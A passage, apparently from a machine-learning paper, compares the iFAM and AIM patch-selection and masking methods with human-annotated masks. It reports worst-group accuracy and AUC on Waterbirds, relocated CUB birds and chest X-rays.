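iFAM and AIM use human masks only to score the results, not in training. An attention loss could train iFAM's selector to match such masks, and a better match would directly limit what the second transformer receives. The loss would also discourage the selector from including furniture or tubes and make it harder to encode the answer in an arbitrary outline. But the selector would still process the whole image, so an unfamiliar background could cause it to choose the wrong patches.

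Results with human annotation suggest how much iFAM could still improve. Applying human masks to the input beat iFAM by only 0.2 points on Waterbirds, with a worst-group accuracy of 97.2%, but by 2.6 points on the relocated CUB birds and 6.1 points of AUC on the X-rays. A different X-ray method that used supervised segmentation reached 82.0%, ten points more than masking the input with human boxes, so hiding everything outside the annotation may not be the best way to use it.

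For AIM, human masks would make the open cells match the bird but would not remove the background information already mixed into those cells. On Waterbirds, Aniraj and colleagues applied the same human masks to the input and to the late features. Masking the late features gave a worst-group accuracy of 84.0%, 13.2 points lower than masking the input and lower than both ordinary classifiers, which used no mask.
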